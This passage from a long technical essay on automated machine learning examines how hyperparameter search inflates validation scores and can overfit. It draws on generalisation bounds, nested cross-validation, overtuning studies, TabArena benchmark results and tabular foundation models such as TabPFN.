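$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

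With probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation errors of all $K$ configurations lie within $\varepsilon$ of their true errors. For 500 configurations and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.070 (seven percentage points) with 1,000 validation cases and 0.007 with 100,000.

The margin counts twice when comparing the tuned model with the default, because the tuned model's true error may be $\varepsilon$ above its validation error and the default's may be $\varepsilon$ below. With 1,000 cases, the theory therefore guarantees only that tuning has made the model no more than 14 points worse. With 100,000 cases, the limit is 1.4 points.

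The margin in this formula depends far more on the number of validation cases than on the number of configurations tried. Going from 500 configurations to 5,000 widens the margin at $n = 1{,}000$ only from 7.0 to 7.8 points, because $K$ is inside a logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many validation cases. To be 95% sure that the chosen configuration is within one point of the best of the 500, the company would need about 198,000 of them.

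Real searches usually do much better than this, for several reasons. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1, so it allows for as much noise as a coin toss produces. The score of a model that errs on 10% of cases has only 60% of that standard deviation. Multiplying by $K$ also treats the 500 configurations as if no two could have misleading scores at the same time. But a random forest with 400 trees and one with 500 make nearly the same mistakes, so validation data that make one look too good will do the same for the other. Finally, the margin has to cover configurations that perform too badly for any tuner to choose.

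### Searches that learn from earlier scores

The formula requires the $K$ configurations to be fixed in advance. It therefore does not apply to Bayesian optimisation, which picks its tenth configuration, for example, after seeing the validation scores of the first nine, so that choice depends on the validation rows.

One fix is to count everything the search *could* have tried. For Auto-WEKA's search space, setting $K$ to 10<sup>47</sup> gives a margin of 24 points with 1,000 validation cases and 2.4 points with 100,000. The bound then holds for the whole space at once, however the search moves through it, but the margin is a little over three times as wide.

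This works much less well once the software builds new predictors from the validation results. For example, if the labels of 1,000 validation customers are coin tosses and 500 models guess at random, the software can reverse the answers of every model that is right less than half the time, then let all 500 vote. Each model now has a tiny advantage on these customers, and the vote combines those advantages. The group will be right about 71% of the time on the validation data but 50% of the time on other customers. Its validation score is 21 points too high, three times the margin for 500 fixed configurations, which doesn't cover the voting group because the group wasn't one of them.

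Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, in a two-class problem, someone who learns the accuracy of $k$ adaptively chosen models on $n$ cases can construct a model whose score is too high by order $\sqrt{k/n}$. This excess grows with the square root of the number of models rather than the square root of its logarithm. They also prove that the worst case is milder when there are many classes.

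AutoML tools such as Auto-sklearn do something similar when they assemble ensembles by validation score. Fifty picks from 500 models allow up to 500<sup>50</sup> ensembles, and the bound for a list that long is 40 points at $n = 1{,}000$, which guarantees almost nothing. The models in a real search are not random guessers, however, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes the absence of such disasters in practice to the similarity of the models that people and programs try. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly checked their progress against the same held-out data. It compared the rankings on that data with the final rankings, on data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

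Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) offers a remedy backed by a proof. The analyst gets answers about the held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm, which limits how much any single row can affect the output. Because the answers reveal little about individual rows, the search can't exploit their peculiarities.

### How good the winner looks

Bounds describe bad cases, but the average effect of choosing the highest-scoring configuration is easier to calculate. Statisticians call this effect selection bias. Suppose 500 configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the tool scores them on 500 validation cases. The standard error of each score, its typical deviation from the true accuracy, is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/500}$, or 1.8 points. The highest of 500 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.0 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring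 configuration will appear to be about 85% accurate.

The same calculation for other searches, with every configuration again 80% accurate, gives these apparent accuracies for the winner:

| Validation cases | 10 configurations | 100 configurations | 500 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.8% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| 5,000 | 80.9% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| 50,000 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 80.5% |

Since all 500 models are equally good here, selection doesn't give the company a worse model, but it does make the company expect too much of it. In general, the inflation is greatest when the candidates are nearly tied, which is also when a wrong choice matters least. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on picking the best option in randomised experiments, reports the same pattern from simulations, with the largest bias when samples were small, outcomes were noisy and options were nearly tied. When one option was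 clearly better, correcting for the bias usually added too much variability to be worthwhile.

The table assumes that the configurations' errors are independent, but they rarely are, because some customers are easy for every model to predict and others are hard. If a validation set happens to contain many easy customers, all the scores rise together. Only luck that the models don't share can help one of them win. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, the winner in the first example would look 81.7% accurate instead of 85.4%.

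Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured how much their own small AutoML tool's reported scores were inflated by choosing models on the test data and reporting the best result. A formula that ignores correlation between scores predicted an inflation of 1.30 points, but the measured figure was 0.27. Part of the difference arises because the formula overstates the expected maximum even for independent scores. The measured inflation still mattered, because the tool's median lead over the better of its two rivals was 0.10 points. When Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches on 104 datasets but chose models using validation data, the tool's share of wins fell from 37.5% to 32.7%. Unequal computing time had contributed more to the tool's original lead than selection had.

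*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports the largest direct measurement of how much tuning on test data raises test accuracy. The researchers trained 36,000 neural networks, using eight network designs on each of five image and language datasets. In each run, they drew 30 random configurations and chose one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. Choosing by test accuracy raised average test accuracy by 0.08 to 2.81 points, depending on the network and dataset. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and dataset, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The gains were smallest on CIFAR-10, the dataset with the most examples. When every design was tuned on the test data, the top-ranked design did not change on any of the five datasets. So the worst-case theory was far too pessimistic for these searches. But they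 were random searches, and the researchers note that a method that learns from earlier scores could produce larger gaps. The study also included no tabular data, which most AutoML tools work on.

### When more searching gives a worse model

A search can make the model itself worse, as well as inflating its score. Statisticians had warned about choosing from too many candidates since at least the 1940s. Ng (1997) published one of the first analyses in machine learning, *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data*, and showed that a model with a higher validation error can be the better choice.

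Suppose that ten of 100 validation customers have the wrong label because of clerical mistakes. A model that is right about every customer will disagree with those ten labels and have a validation error of 10%. Any model with an error of 8% must agree with at least two of the mistakes, so it is wrong about those customers. A short list of candidates may not include such a model, but a list of thousands probably does, and a tuner will select it over the perfect model.

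In practice, nobody knows how many labels are wrong. Ng's method, LOOCVCV, uses the validation data to estimate how the true error of the best of $n$ models changes as $n$ grows. If the estimated error is lowest at $n = 50$ and the search has produced 1,000 models, the method picks a model ranked at about the top 2%, where the best of 50 would typically fall, and skips those ranked above it. In Ng's experiments, this consistently beat picking the model with the lowest validation error. Schneider and colleagues point out that the method can be too cautious when the data contain little noise.

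*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows how tuning can overfit. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 rows each, which let them calculate the true error. On each dataset, a program adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to lower its cross-validation error. Averaged over the datasets, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the program began to fit chance patterns in the 64 rows.

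They then compared two versions of the classifier on thirteen standard benchmark datasets. The simple version had two hyperparameters, one of which set how quickly the influence of a training example fades with distance. The flexible version had a separate setting of this kind for every feature. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so the best flexible model can never be worse. But the tuned flexible model had a significantly higher test error on most of the datasets and was significantly better on only one, which had 1,300 training rows. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training rows and 13 features, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple model, although its cross-validation error was lower.

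Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance in a validation score matters at least as much as being right on average. A score that is always three points too optimistic still ranks configurations correctly, while one that is right on average but varies widely between samples does not. Their remedies include using larger validation sets, stopping the search early, tuning fewer hyperparameters, and averaging over good settings instead of picking one. For a user with a few hundred rows, a larger search space can therefore make the result worse.

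### A fair estimate from nested cross-validation

For a company with plenty of data, a test set is enough. With a single finished model, $K$ is 1, and the margin from the bound is 4.3 points for 1,000 test cases. A hospital with 300 patients can't spare that many. Nested cross-validation lets it use every patient for both purposes:

1. Split the data into, say, five outer folds and put one aside.
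2. Run the whole search on the other four, with its own inner cross-validation, and keep the winner.
3. Retrain the winner on those four folds and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the five scores.

No model is scored on patients whose data were used to choose it, so the average is free of selection bias. The five searches may well pick five different configurations, which is not a problem because the average estimates how well the *procedure* of searching and training works on data like these. To get a model for use, the hospital runs the search once more on all 300 patients. The estimate tends to be slightly pessimistic because each of the five searches used only 240 patients.

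The main drawback is the amount of computation. A search over 500 configurations with three inner folds takes 1,500 training runs, and repeating it for five outer folds takes 7,500. Every step that learns from the labels, including feature selection and ensemble weighting, has to be inside the loop. If an analyst picks the twenty most predictive columns from the full table before splitting it, the outer folds have already influenced the model.

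Cawley and Talbot compared nested cross-validation with a common shortcut, which is to tune once on all the data and then cross-validate with those settings. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all thirteen datasets, even though there were only two hyperparameters to tune. On breast-cancer data, the estimate was 26.3% with the shortcut and 27.5% with nested cross-validation. This 1.2-point difference is several times larger than the 0.2-point gap between the best and worst of three algorithms in a fair comparison on the same dataset. A researcher who used the shortcut for one algorithm and nested cross-validation for the others could easily have concluded that the wrong algorithm was best.

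Even the nested estimate has a margin of error, and its size is hard to determine. Cawley and Talbot cite a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that there is no unbiased estimate of the variance of k-fold cross-validation. The folds' training sets overlap, so their scores are not independent.

### Recent work on how much data tuning needs

Many hyperparameters can take any value in a range, which makes the number of configurations infinite and the simple bound useless. Theorists then replace the logarithm of $K$ with a measure of how flexible the hyperparameters are. One such measure is the pseudo-dimension. It is the size of the largest set of problems that can be given loss thresholds, one per problem, so that every possible pattern of losses above and below the thresholds is produced by some setting of the hyperparameters.

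Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, start from a classical result of this kind. If losses lie between $-H$ and $H$, then

$$N = O\left(\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\text{Pdim} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

examples are enough for the hyperparameters that do best on them to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability $1-\delta$. Their own contribution is to work out how large the pseudo-dimension is when the training loss consists of polynomial pieces, as it does for many standard methods. They prove upper limits, and lower limits that nearly match, so future work on this class of problems cannot improve the results by much. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) had already given guarantees for tuning several hyperparameters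 against a validation loss, and the new bounds are sharper.

In these results, $N$ is the number of problems, each with its own training and validation data, and not the number of customers. The theory fits a phone company that operates in 40 countries and wants one set of hyperparameters that will also work in a forty-first. Each country is one problem, so $N = 40$. A company with a single table of data has $N = 1$, however many customers the table contains.

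*Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks (2025)* does address the case of a single table, by treating each random split into training and validation rows as a separate problem. When an analyst tunes the penalty in a linear regression with $d$ features, on the order of $\ln d/\varepsilon^2$ splits are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best validation loss. The analyst can use this bound to judge when more splits are no longer useful. But all the splits reuse the same rows, so the bound does not show that those rows are representative of new customers.

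Theory is less developed for the large neural networks and mixed search spaces of current tools. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (2025) contrasts its results with those for Hyperband, a popular method that stops weak candidates early. Hyperband's guarantees concern finding the best of the configurations it has sampled, and assume that the sample contains a good one. The newer results cover a whole continuous range of hyperparameter values, but only for losses with a suitable mathematical structure, and they ignore computing time. Because the $O$ notation also hides constants, a user cannot look up how many rows a particular search requires from either kind of result.

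### No free lunch

The results so far compare a tuned model with others in the search space. A different theorem rules out a tool that does well on every problem. The version in *Statistical Learning Theory*, an online chapter, is about predicting one of two classes and counts the share of wrong predictions. Let $A$ be any learning algorithm, $X$ the set of possible cases, and $m$ the number of training cases, with $m < |X|/2$. Then there is a distribution $D$ over cases and labels for which both of these hold:

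- some function $f$ predicts every label correctly, so its error is 0;
- with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the $m$ training cases, the predictor that $A$ learns from them has an error of at least 1/8.

The proof takes $2m$ equally likely cases and considers every possible way of labelling them. The algorithm trains on at most half of the cases. For each remaining case, its prediction is wrong under half of the labellings, so its error averaged over all labellings is at least ½ × ½ = ¼. At least one labelling must therefore give it an expected error of ¼ or more. Because the error can't exceed 1, under that labelling it must be at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

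An AutoML tool turns training data into a predictor, so the whole tool counts as one algorithm $A$, including its search, its ensembles and what it has learned from earlier datasets. The theorem still applies when the search space includes more algorithms. It also applies to a data scientist who works only from the table.

The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. If they were, nearly every labelling would look like a series of coin tosses, and customers with almost identical records would be no more likely to behave alike than any other two. In practice, similar customers often behave alike. Auto-sklearn's head start from earlier datasets is some evidence that different problems also share regularities.

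The reply is only partly convincing. The theorem shows that for each algorithm a bad problem exists, but gives no reason to expect that problem in a phone company's records. A tool's success still depends on how well its built-in assumptions fit the data. A tool that leads on a hundred public datasets has assumptions that suit those datasets. A domain expert may know that a new dataset is different, for example because a billing code changed its meaning in March, and the tool could not learn this from the table.

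### Errors that no search can remove

The true error of a tuned model can be split into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{E_{\min}}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{\left(E_{\text{space}} - E_{\min}\right)}_{\text{limits of the search space}} + \underbrace{\left(\text{error} - E_{\text{space}}\right)}_{\text{limits of the search}}$$

Here $E_{\min}$ is the lowest error that any rule could reach with the available columns, and $E_{\text{space}}$ is the lowest error that any configuration in the search space reaches with the available training data. More or better search can reduce only the third part.

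The error floor exists because the columns don't fully determine the outcome. If 30% of customers with the same record leave, the best prediction for all of them is "stays", which will be wrong 30% of the time. In Cawley and Talbot's artificial data, where two classes overlap, the floor was 12.38%. With 4,096 training rows and hyperparameters tuned on the true error, their classifier had an error of 12.50%, so more tuning could have lowered it by at most 0.12 percentage points.

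Some apparent noise is missing information. Suppose a quarter of those customers had received an offer from a competitor, and 90% of them left, compared with 10% of the rest. A column recording the offer would lower the error floor from 30% to 10%. If the company never collected that data, no tuner can find it, and a person has to think of asking for it.

The second part is large when the search space contains no good model. *Overfitting*, a section of an online textbook, calls this problem representation bias and distinguishes it from search bias, where a good model exists but the algorithm has not searched far enough to find it. The two can look the same to a user because the validation error stops falling in both cases. For example, customers might leave when their calls drop sharply from one month to the next. If the tool can fit only a straight-line formula to this month's calls, a longer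 search will not help. A larger search space might help, but it can also increase the third part, as it did on the heart-disease data.

The equation assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. When they don't, the resulting loss can easily exceed the error from selection bias. Fregonara and colleagues cite work by Recht and others, who built new test sets for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones. Choosing configurations on the test data had inflated CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The models ranked in roughly the same order on the new images, so the original scores were more reliable for choosing between models than for predicting their accuracy.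 A phone company whose competitor has just cut prices has no assurance that its models' ranking will hold, and validating on more of last year's customers would only estimate last year's error more precisely.

The loss itself may also be the wrong one, for example when the call centre can reach only 200 customers a day. Suppose model A has a balanced error rate of 22% and model B one of 24%, but the 200 customers whom A ranks as most likely to leave include 90 who really will, while B's include 120. A tuner told to minimise the balanced error rate will keep A, and with enough validation data the bound would confirm that it chose correctly. Critics of machine-learning benchmarks make a related point with Goodhart's law, as Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, relates: competitive pressure on a statistical measure tends to spoil it as a measure. The company's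 problem has a simple solution, which is to score each model by the number of leavers in its top 200. But the tuner can use that score only if somebody tells it about the call centre. (A later section describes real projects that optimised the wrong target.)

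## Benchmark tests of automated tuning

### What tuning gains over default settings

A benchmark is a fixed collection of datasets with rules for splitting and scoring them, so researchers can compare programs on equal terms. The AutoML Benchmark, which Gijsbers and colleagues released in 2019 and updated in 2024, runs complete AutoML tools on 104 datasets with a limit of four hours. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from this and twelve other benchmarks by hand and kept 51. Only 15 of the AutoML Benchmark's 104 passed. Reasons for rejection included duplicates, tables made from images, tasks never meant as prediction problems, and preprocessing that leaked the answer. A tool's lead on the older benchmark is therefore weaker evidence about real projects than it would be if all 104 datasets had passed.

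The 51 surviving tables range from 748 to 150,000 rows and come from ten fields, including finance and healthcare, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). On each table, Erickson and colleagues ran most algorithms with their default configuration and 200 random ones, scored every configuration by eight-fold cross-validation, and tested the best one on outer test folds. This is the nested design described in the previous section. The leaderboard is public, and anyone can submit a new method.

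TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess. If two methods have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected probability that A beats B on a dataset is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means winning 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

The most recent figures that separate default from tuned performance come from *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026), a September report by a company that sells a competing model. The report takes the older algorithms' scores from TabArena's own runs. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are widely used versions of gradient boosting, and RealMLP is a neural network. The last column is calculated from the formula.

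| Algorithm | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled | Chance that tuned beats default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 1,178 | 1,362 | 1,404 | 74% |
| XGBoost | 1,203 | 1,329 | 1,352 | 67% |
| CatBoost | 1,355 | 1,382 | 1,394 | 54% |
| RealMLP | 1,217 | 1,401 | 1,474 | 74% |

Tuning usually helps, but Elo reflects only how often a method wins, not by how much. TabArena also reports how much a method's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. For LightGBM, this figure is 20.6% with default settings and 17.1% after tuning, which implies that tuning removes about 4% of the error. An error rate of 10% would fall to roughly 9.6%. For CatBoost, tuning removes less than 1% of the error. These conversions are rough because they start from averages over datasets. Tuning raises the training time per thousand rows from two seconds to seven minutes for LightGBM,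 and from six seconds to 22 minutes for CatBoost.

CatBoost with default settings does almost as well as tuned LightGBM and slightly better than tuned XGBoost, so a user who knows which algorithm to start with can skip much of the search. Data scientists can easily learn this, but the non-specialists described in the Auto-WEKA paper lacked such knowledge, so automated tools are worth more to them than the comparison with a good default suggests.

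The search also produces many decent models that a tool can combine. When Erickson and colleagues first ran the benchmark in 2025, CatBoost ranked first among algorithms that were only tuned. Once they averaged several tuned configurations of each algorithm, LightGBM and two neural networks overtook it. These results all come from random search with a fixed list of configurations, so they may understate what Bayesian optimisation would achieve.

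### How often a search loses what it gained

An average gain can hide searches that made the model worse. Schneider and colleagues measured how often this happens. Write $\lambda^{*}_t$ for the leader after $t$ trials, the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. In symbols, overtuning is its true error minus the lowest true error of any leader up to that point:

$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^{*}_t) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^{*}_{t'}).$$

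Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement that any leader had made over the starting configuration $\lambda_1$:

$$\text{relative overtuning}_t = \frac{\text{overtuning}_t}{\text{test}(\lambda_1) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^{*}_{t'})}.$$

Suppose the phone company's default configuration has a true error of 30%, an early leader has 24%, and the final leader has 26%. Overtuning is two points. The search gained six points and then lost two of them, so relative overtuning is one third. A value of 1 means the search lost its whole gain, and a value above 1 means the company would have done better to keep the default.

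Schneider and colleagues calculated this for seven published collections of tuning runs: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and a set from an experiment on reshuffling, described below. They chose collections that recorded both validation and test scores. The runs used random search or a fixed grid, from which the researchers could simulate random search.

About 60% of the runs analysed had no overtuning. In 70%, the search lost less than a tenth of its gain. In about 10%, it lost the whole gain and ended with a model worse than the one it started with. The FCNet collection had almost no overtuning, while in TabRepo and the reshuffling data more than half the runs had some and over 15% lost the whole gain.

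These percentages exclude about 38.5% of all runs. Schneider and colleagues set aside every run in which test performance improved by less than 0.001, on a scale where accuracy ranges from 0 to 1. If no leader ever improved on the starting configuration, the denominator of relative overtuning is zero, and if the improvement was tiny, the ratio becomes enormous.

The exclusion makes sense for a ratio but changes what the 10% means. It is 10% of the remaining 61.5%, or about 6% of all runs. The other 38.5% gained practically nothing even at their best moment, and some of them probably ended below their starting point, since the configuration that leads on validation data can easily be worse than the default. The share of searches that made the model worse therefore lies between 6% and 45%. In roughly 45% of runs, the user got no worthwhile improvement for the computing time. Those runs did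 not necessarily make the model worse, but the result is much less favorable to tuning than "90% of searches kept some of their gain" suggests.

Two other features of the data affect the figures in opposite directions. Some runs started from a random configuration instead of a sensible default, which makes improvement easier. The test scores are also estimates from limited data, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, so some of the measured overtuning is probably noise.

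### What makes overtuning more likely

The reshuffling data, which Nagler and colleagues produced in 2024, cover every combination of four algorithms, three measures of success, three dataset sizes and four ways of validating. They repeated each combination ten times on each of ten datasets, for a total of 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. All the searches had two classes to predict and 5,000 test rows.

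Schneider and colleagues fitted two statistical models to these runs, one for whether overtuning occurred and one for how large it was when it did. The table converts the models' coefficients into multipliers. The reference case is an elastic net (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) tuned for accuracy on 500 rows with a single holdout set. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer. Log loss penalises confident wrong predictions heavily.

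| Change from the reference case | Odds of any overtuning | Size of relative overtuning, if any |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rows | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 rows | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| ROC AUC | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
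| CatBoost | × 5.0 | × 15 |

More data and more careful validation both help, as the theory predicts. The choice of algorithm has the largest effect. CatBoost's multiplier for size is very high partly because of how the measure works. If tuning can improve an algorithm only slightly, a small loss is a large fraction of the gain. CatBoost also had the least to gain from tuning of any algorithm on TabArena, which uses different datasets.

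The odds of overtuning rise during a search and level off after about 380 of the 500 configurations. The models contain no interaction terms, so multiplying several rows of the table gives only a rough answer. In the raw data, for example, CatBoost overtuned substantially with a single holdout set, but repeated cross-validation removed most of this overtuning.

### Remedies and their costs

Repeated cross-validation was the most dependable remedy. For CatBoost tuned by ROC AUC on 500 rows, the fitted coefficients imply that the configuration chosen with a holdout set scores about 0.029 below the best of the 500 configurations tried. With five-fold cross-validation repeated five times, the gap falls to about 0.022. This takes 25 training runs per configuration instead of one, which is practical on a table of 500 rows, where the problem is worst.

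Reshuffling means drawing a new split for each configuration instead of scoring all of them on the same one. With a fixed split, a configuration that happens to suit those particular validation rows keeps its advantage throughout the search. Across all 500-trial random searches, reshuffling increased the odds of overtuning by 4% and its size by 5%. But with a single holdout set and ROC AUC, it cut both by nearly a quarter and brought the chosen model's performance 0.006 closer to that of the best one tried, though it also made the chosen model's validation score over-optimistic by a further 0.055. A company that reshuffles therefore has more need of a separate test set to estimate how well its model will perform.

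Early stopping ends the search when further gains look smaller than the noise in the validation scores. Schneider and colleagues tested it with HEBO, a Bayesian optimiser, and five-fold cross-validation. Overtuning was about 24% smaller where it occurred, an effect they consider modest. Stopping early can also miss a better configuration. A fourth idea is to keep a separate set of rows just for the final choice. In Lévesque's 2018 study of 118 datasets, this did worse than doing nothing because it took data away from the search.

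Tuning can still be worthwhile when it leads to overtuning. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one procedure tries a single configuration and gets a true error of 35%, while another tries ten and ends at 22% after earlier selecting a configuration with 20%. Only the second has overtuned, but it is clearly the better choice because its final error is still much lower.

### Does a smarter search overfit more?

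In theory, a search that learns from its validation scores can exploit noise in those scores more than random search can. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn tested this in 2025 by comparing random search with the Bayesian optimiser SMAC3 on 64 datasets. According to a summary by Schneider and colleagues, the gap between validation and test scores was larger with SMAC3 and grew with the number of trials. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap caused by choosing the configuration with the best validation score, but the part caused by the optimiser adapting to the scores could persist. In 2019, Fabris and Freitas had studied Auto-sklearn on 17 datasets and found no significant link between the number of trials and the gap.

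Yet SMAC3's final models did slightly better on test data than those from random search. In the reshuffling data, Schneider and colleagues found that Bayesian optimisation raised the odds of some overtuning by 9% to 21%, depending on the program, but made the overtuning about a quarter smaller. HEBO's final choices were also significantly closer to the best configuration tried, though SMAC3's were not. A smarter search therefore seems to give users a more misleading score but a model that is at least as good.

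In the Kaggle study covered in the previous section, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether models scored better on reused data than on fresh data. They did not test whether an entrant had abandoned a better model along the way, which could have happened even if the gap between the two scores was modest. Their finding of little substantial overfitting therefore need not be a contradiction.

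### Automated tools against hand-built models

Human results are a harder test than a default configuration for software that might replace a data scientist. *Can AutoML outperform humans?* (Hanussek, Blohm and Kintz, 2020) used this test. It ran four tools (TPOT, H2O, Auto-sklearn and AutoGluon) for an hour per fold on twelve popular tasks from OpenML, a website where people share datasets and upload results. The human score for each task was the best result on the website's leaderboard that did not mention an AutoML method. The best tool matched or beat the human score on seven of the twelve tasks.

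The individual results are less impressive than the total. Three of the seven were ties on datasets that both humans and automated tools predicted perfectly. The best human entry won the other three classification tasks, each by less than 1%. On German credit data, for example, the best human ROC AUC was 0.807 and the best automated one was 0.799. When the best automated tool had five hours per fold instead of one, its score fell to 0.789.

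All four of AutoML's outright wins were on tasks that required predicting a number. It won two of them by about 2%. On the other two, it cut the error by 73% and 97%, which suggests that the human entries were poor or that the two sides' errors were not comparable.

The experiment's main weakness is its human baseline. People had uploaded more than 1.8 million runs for the six classification tasks and only 377 for the six numerical ones, so AutoML won on tasks that almost nobody had tried. On the classification tasks, the top entry was the luckiest of a huge number, so selection bias inflates its score. Nobody recorded how long the entrants worked or how skilled they were, and an entry that did not mention automation may still have come from a script. Because the experiment compares software with a website's archive, it gives little evidence of what one competent data scientist would achieve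 in a week.

Hanussek and colleagues added a thirteenth dataset from their own work, with over 300,000 records of damage events. AutoML's average error was 25% lower than the error of the model they had built by conventional methods. But data scientists had already cleaned the data, which was unsuitable for machine learning in its original state. The result is good evidence that the software can do the last stage of a project once people have done the earlier ones.

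The data scientist in the RelBench study, described earlier, is a better human baseline, but used automated tuning as a tool instead of competing with it. TabArena has no human competitor at all. Erickson and colleagues note that they did not add features to the tables and that doing so could change the ranking. (The next section covers agents that compete with people on Kaggle.)

### How a tabular foundation model predicts without a search

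Since 2023, tabular foundation models have overtaken tuned models on many benchmarks. The first widely known one, TabPFN, is a neural network that its developers train once on millions of prediction problems. Users then apply it to their own tables without tuning or further training.

Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) trained a recent model of this kind, described in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, only on artificial tables. To make each table, a program draws a random causal graph (a diagram of which quantities influence which others) and a random function for every link. It generates rows from the graph, turns some quantities into columns, and hides the rest. Then it adds the flaws of real data, such as noisy measurements, rounding and missing values. One column becomes the target. The network receives some rows with their target values, predicts those of the other rows, and adjusts its parameters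 to reduce the error. The largest version was trained on about 138 million such tables, which took around 11,600 hours of computing on graphics processors.

After this training, the network approximates a calculation that would otherwise be far too slow:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\; p(\phi \mid D)\; d\phi.$$

Here $x$ is a new customer's record, $y$ is whether the customer leaves, and $D$ is the set of customers whose outcome the company knows. Each $\phi$ is a process that could have generated the data. The formula averages the predictions of all these processes, giving more weight to those that fit $D$ well. An AutoML tool tries some candidate models and keeps the best, while a foundation model approximates this average over all the processes that its artificial tables cover.

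For the phone company, the prediction works like this:

1. The network converts each cell of the table into a list of numbers. For customers with a known outcome, it adds the outcome.
2. It compares values within each column and then within each row, several times over, and condenses each customer into a single list of numbers.
3. It compares each new customer with the labelled ones and outputs a probability of leaving.
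4. It repeats this for up to 16 versions of the table, with the columns in different orders and on different scales, and averages the results.

The network's parameters stay fixed throughout. The labelled customers are part of its input, much as examples can be part of a language model's prompt. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that models with quite different designs share a simple last step, in which they predict from the labelled rows most similar to the new one.

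A user who makes no choices based on validation data cannot overtune. The developers now make those choices when they compare designs on public datasets before releasing a model. In *TabPFN-3*, Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues (2026) left 26 of the 300 datasets in the TALENT benchmark out of one evaluation because developers had already used them to design earlier models. Excluding them removes the most obvious source of bias, but researchers have now seen results on most popular benchmarks many times.

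Cheng and colleagues warn that wrong labels among the known cases can make the models' predictions worse without anyone noticing. They also point out that developers usually discard artificial tables with little predictable signal, so the models may be less reliable on similar real data, such as records used to predict which customers will respond to a letter.

### Results by dataset size

In 2025, the version of TabPFN that Erickson and colleagues tested could handle only 10,000 training rows. It led on tables of that size, while ensembles of tuned neural networks and trees led overall. The limit has since risen to a million rows. These are the Elo ratings that Prior Labs reported for September 2026:

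| Method | All 51 tables | Up to 10,000 training rows (36) | 10,000 to 100,000 (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, no tuning | 1,866 | 1,796 | 2,293 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, "extreme" setting, four hours | 1,737 | 1,689 | 2,022 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,474 | 1,455 | 1,608 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,404 | 1,372 | 1,572 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,394 | 1,349 | 1,600 |

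TabPFN-3.5 should beat the best conventional algorithm on 88% of the smaller tables and 98% of the larger ones. By the same rough conversion as before, its error is about 10% lower than that of tuned and ensembled LightGBM. Changing the kind of model has thus reduced error about twice as much as tuning and ensembling LightGBM did. The error of AutoGluon, a full AutoML system, is only about 2% higher than TabPFN-3.5's. AutoGluon's previous version already included an older TabPFN, according to Grinsztajn and colleagues, so the comparison is partly between one foundation model and a system built around others.

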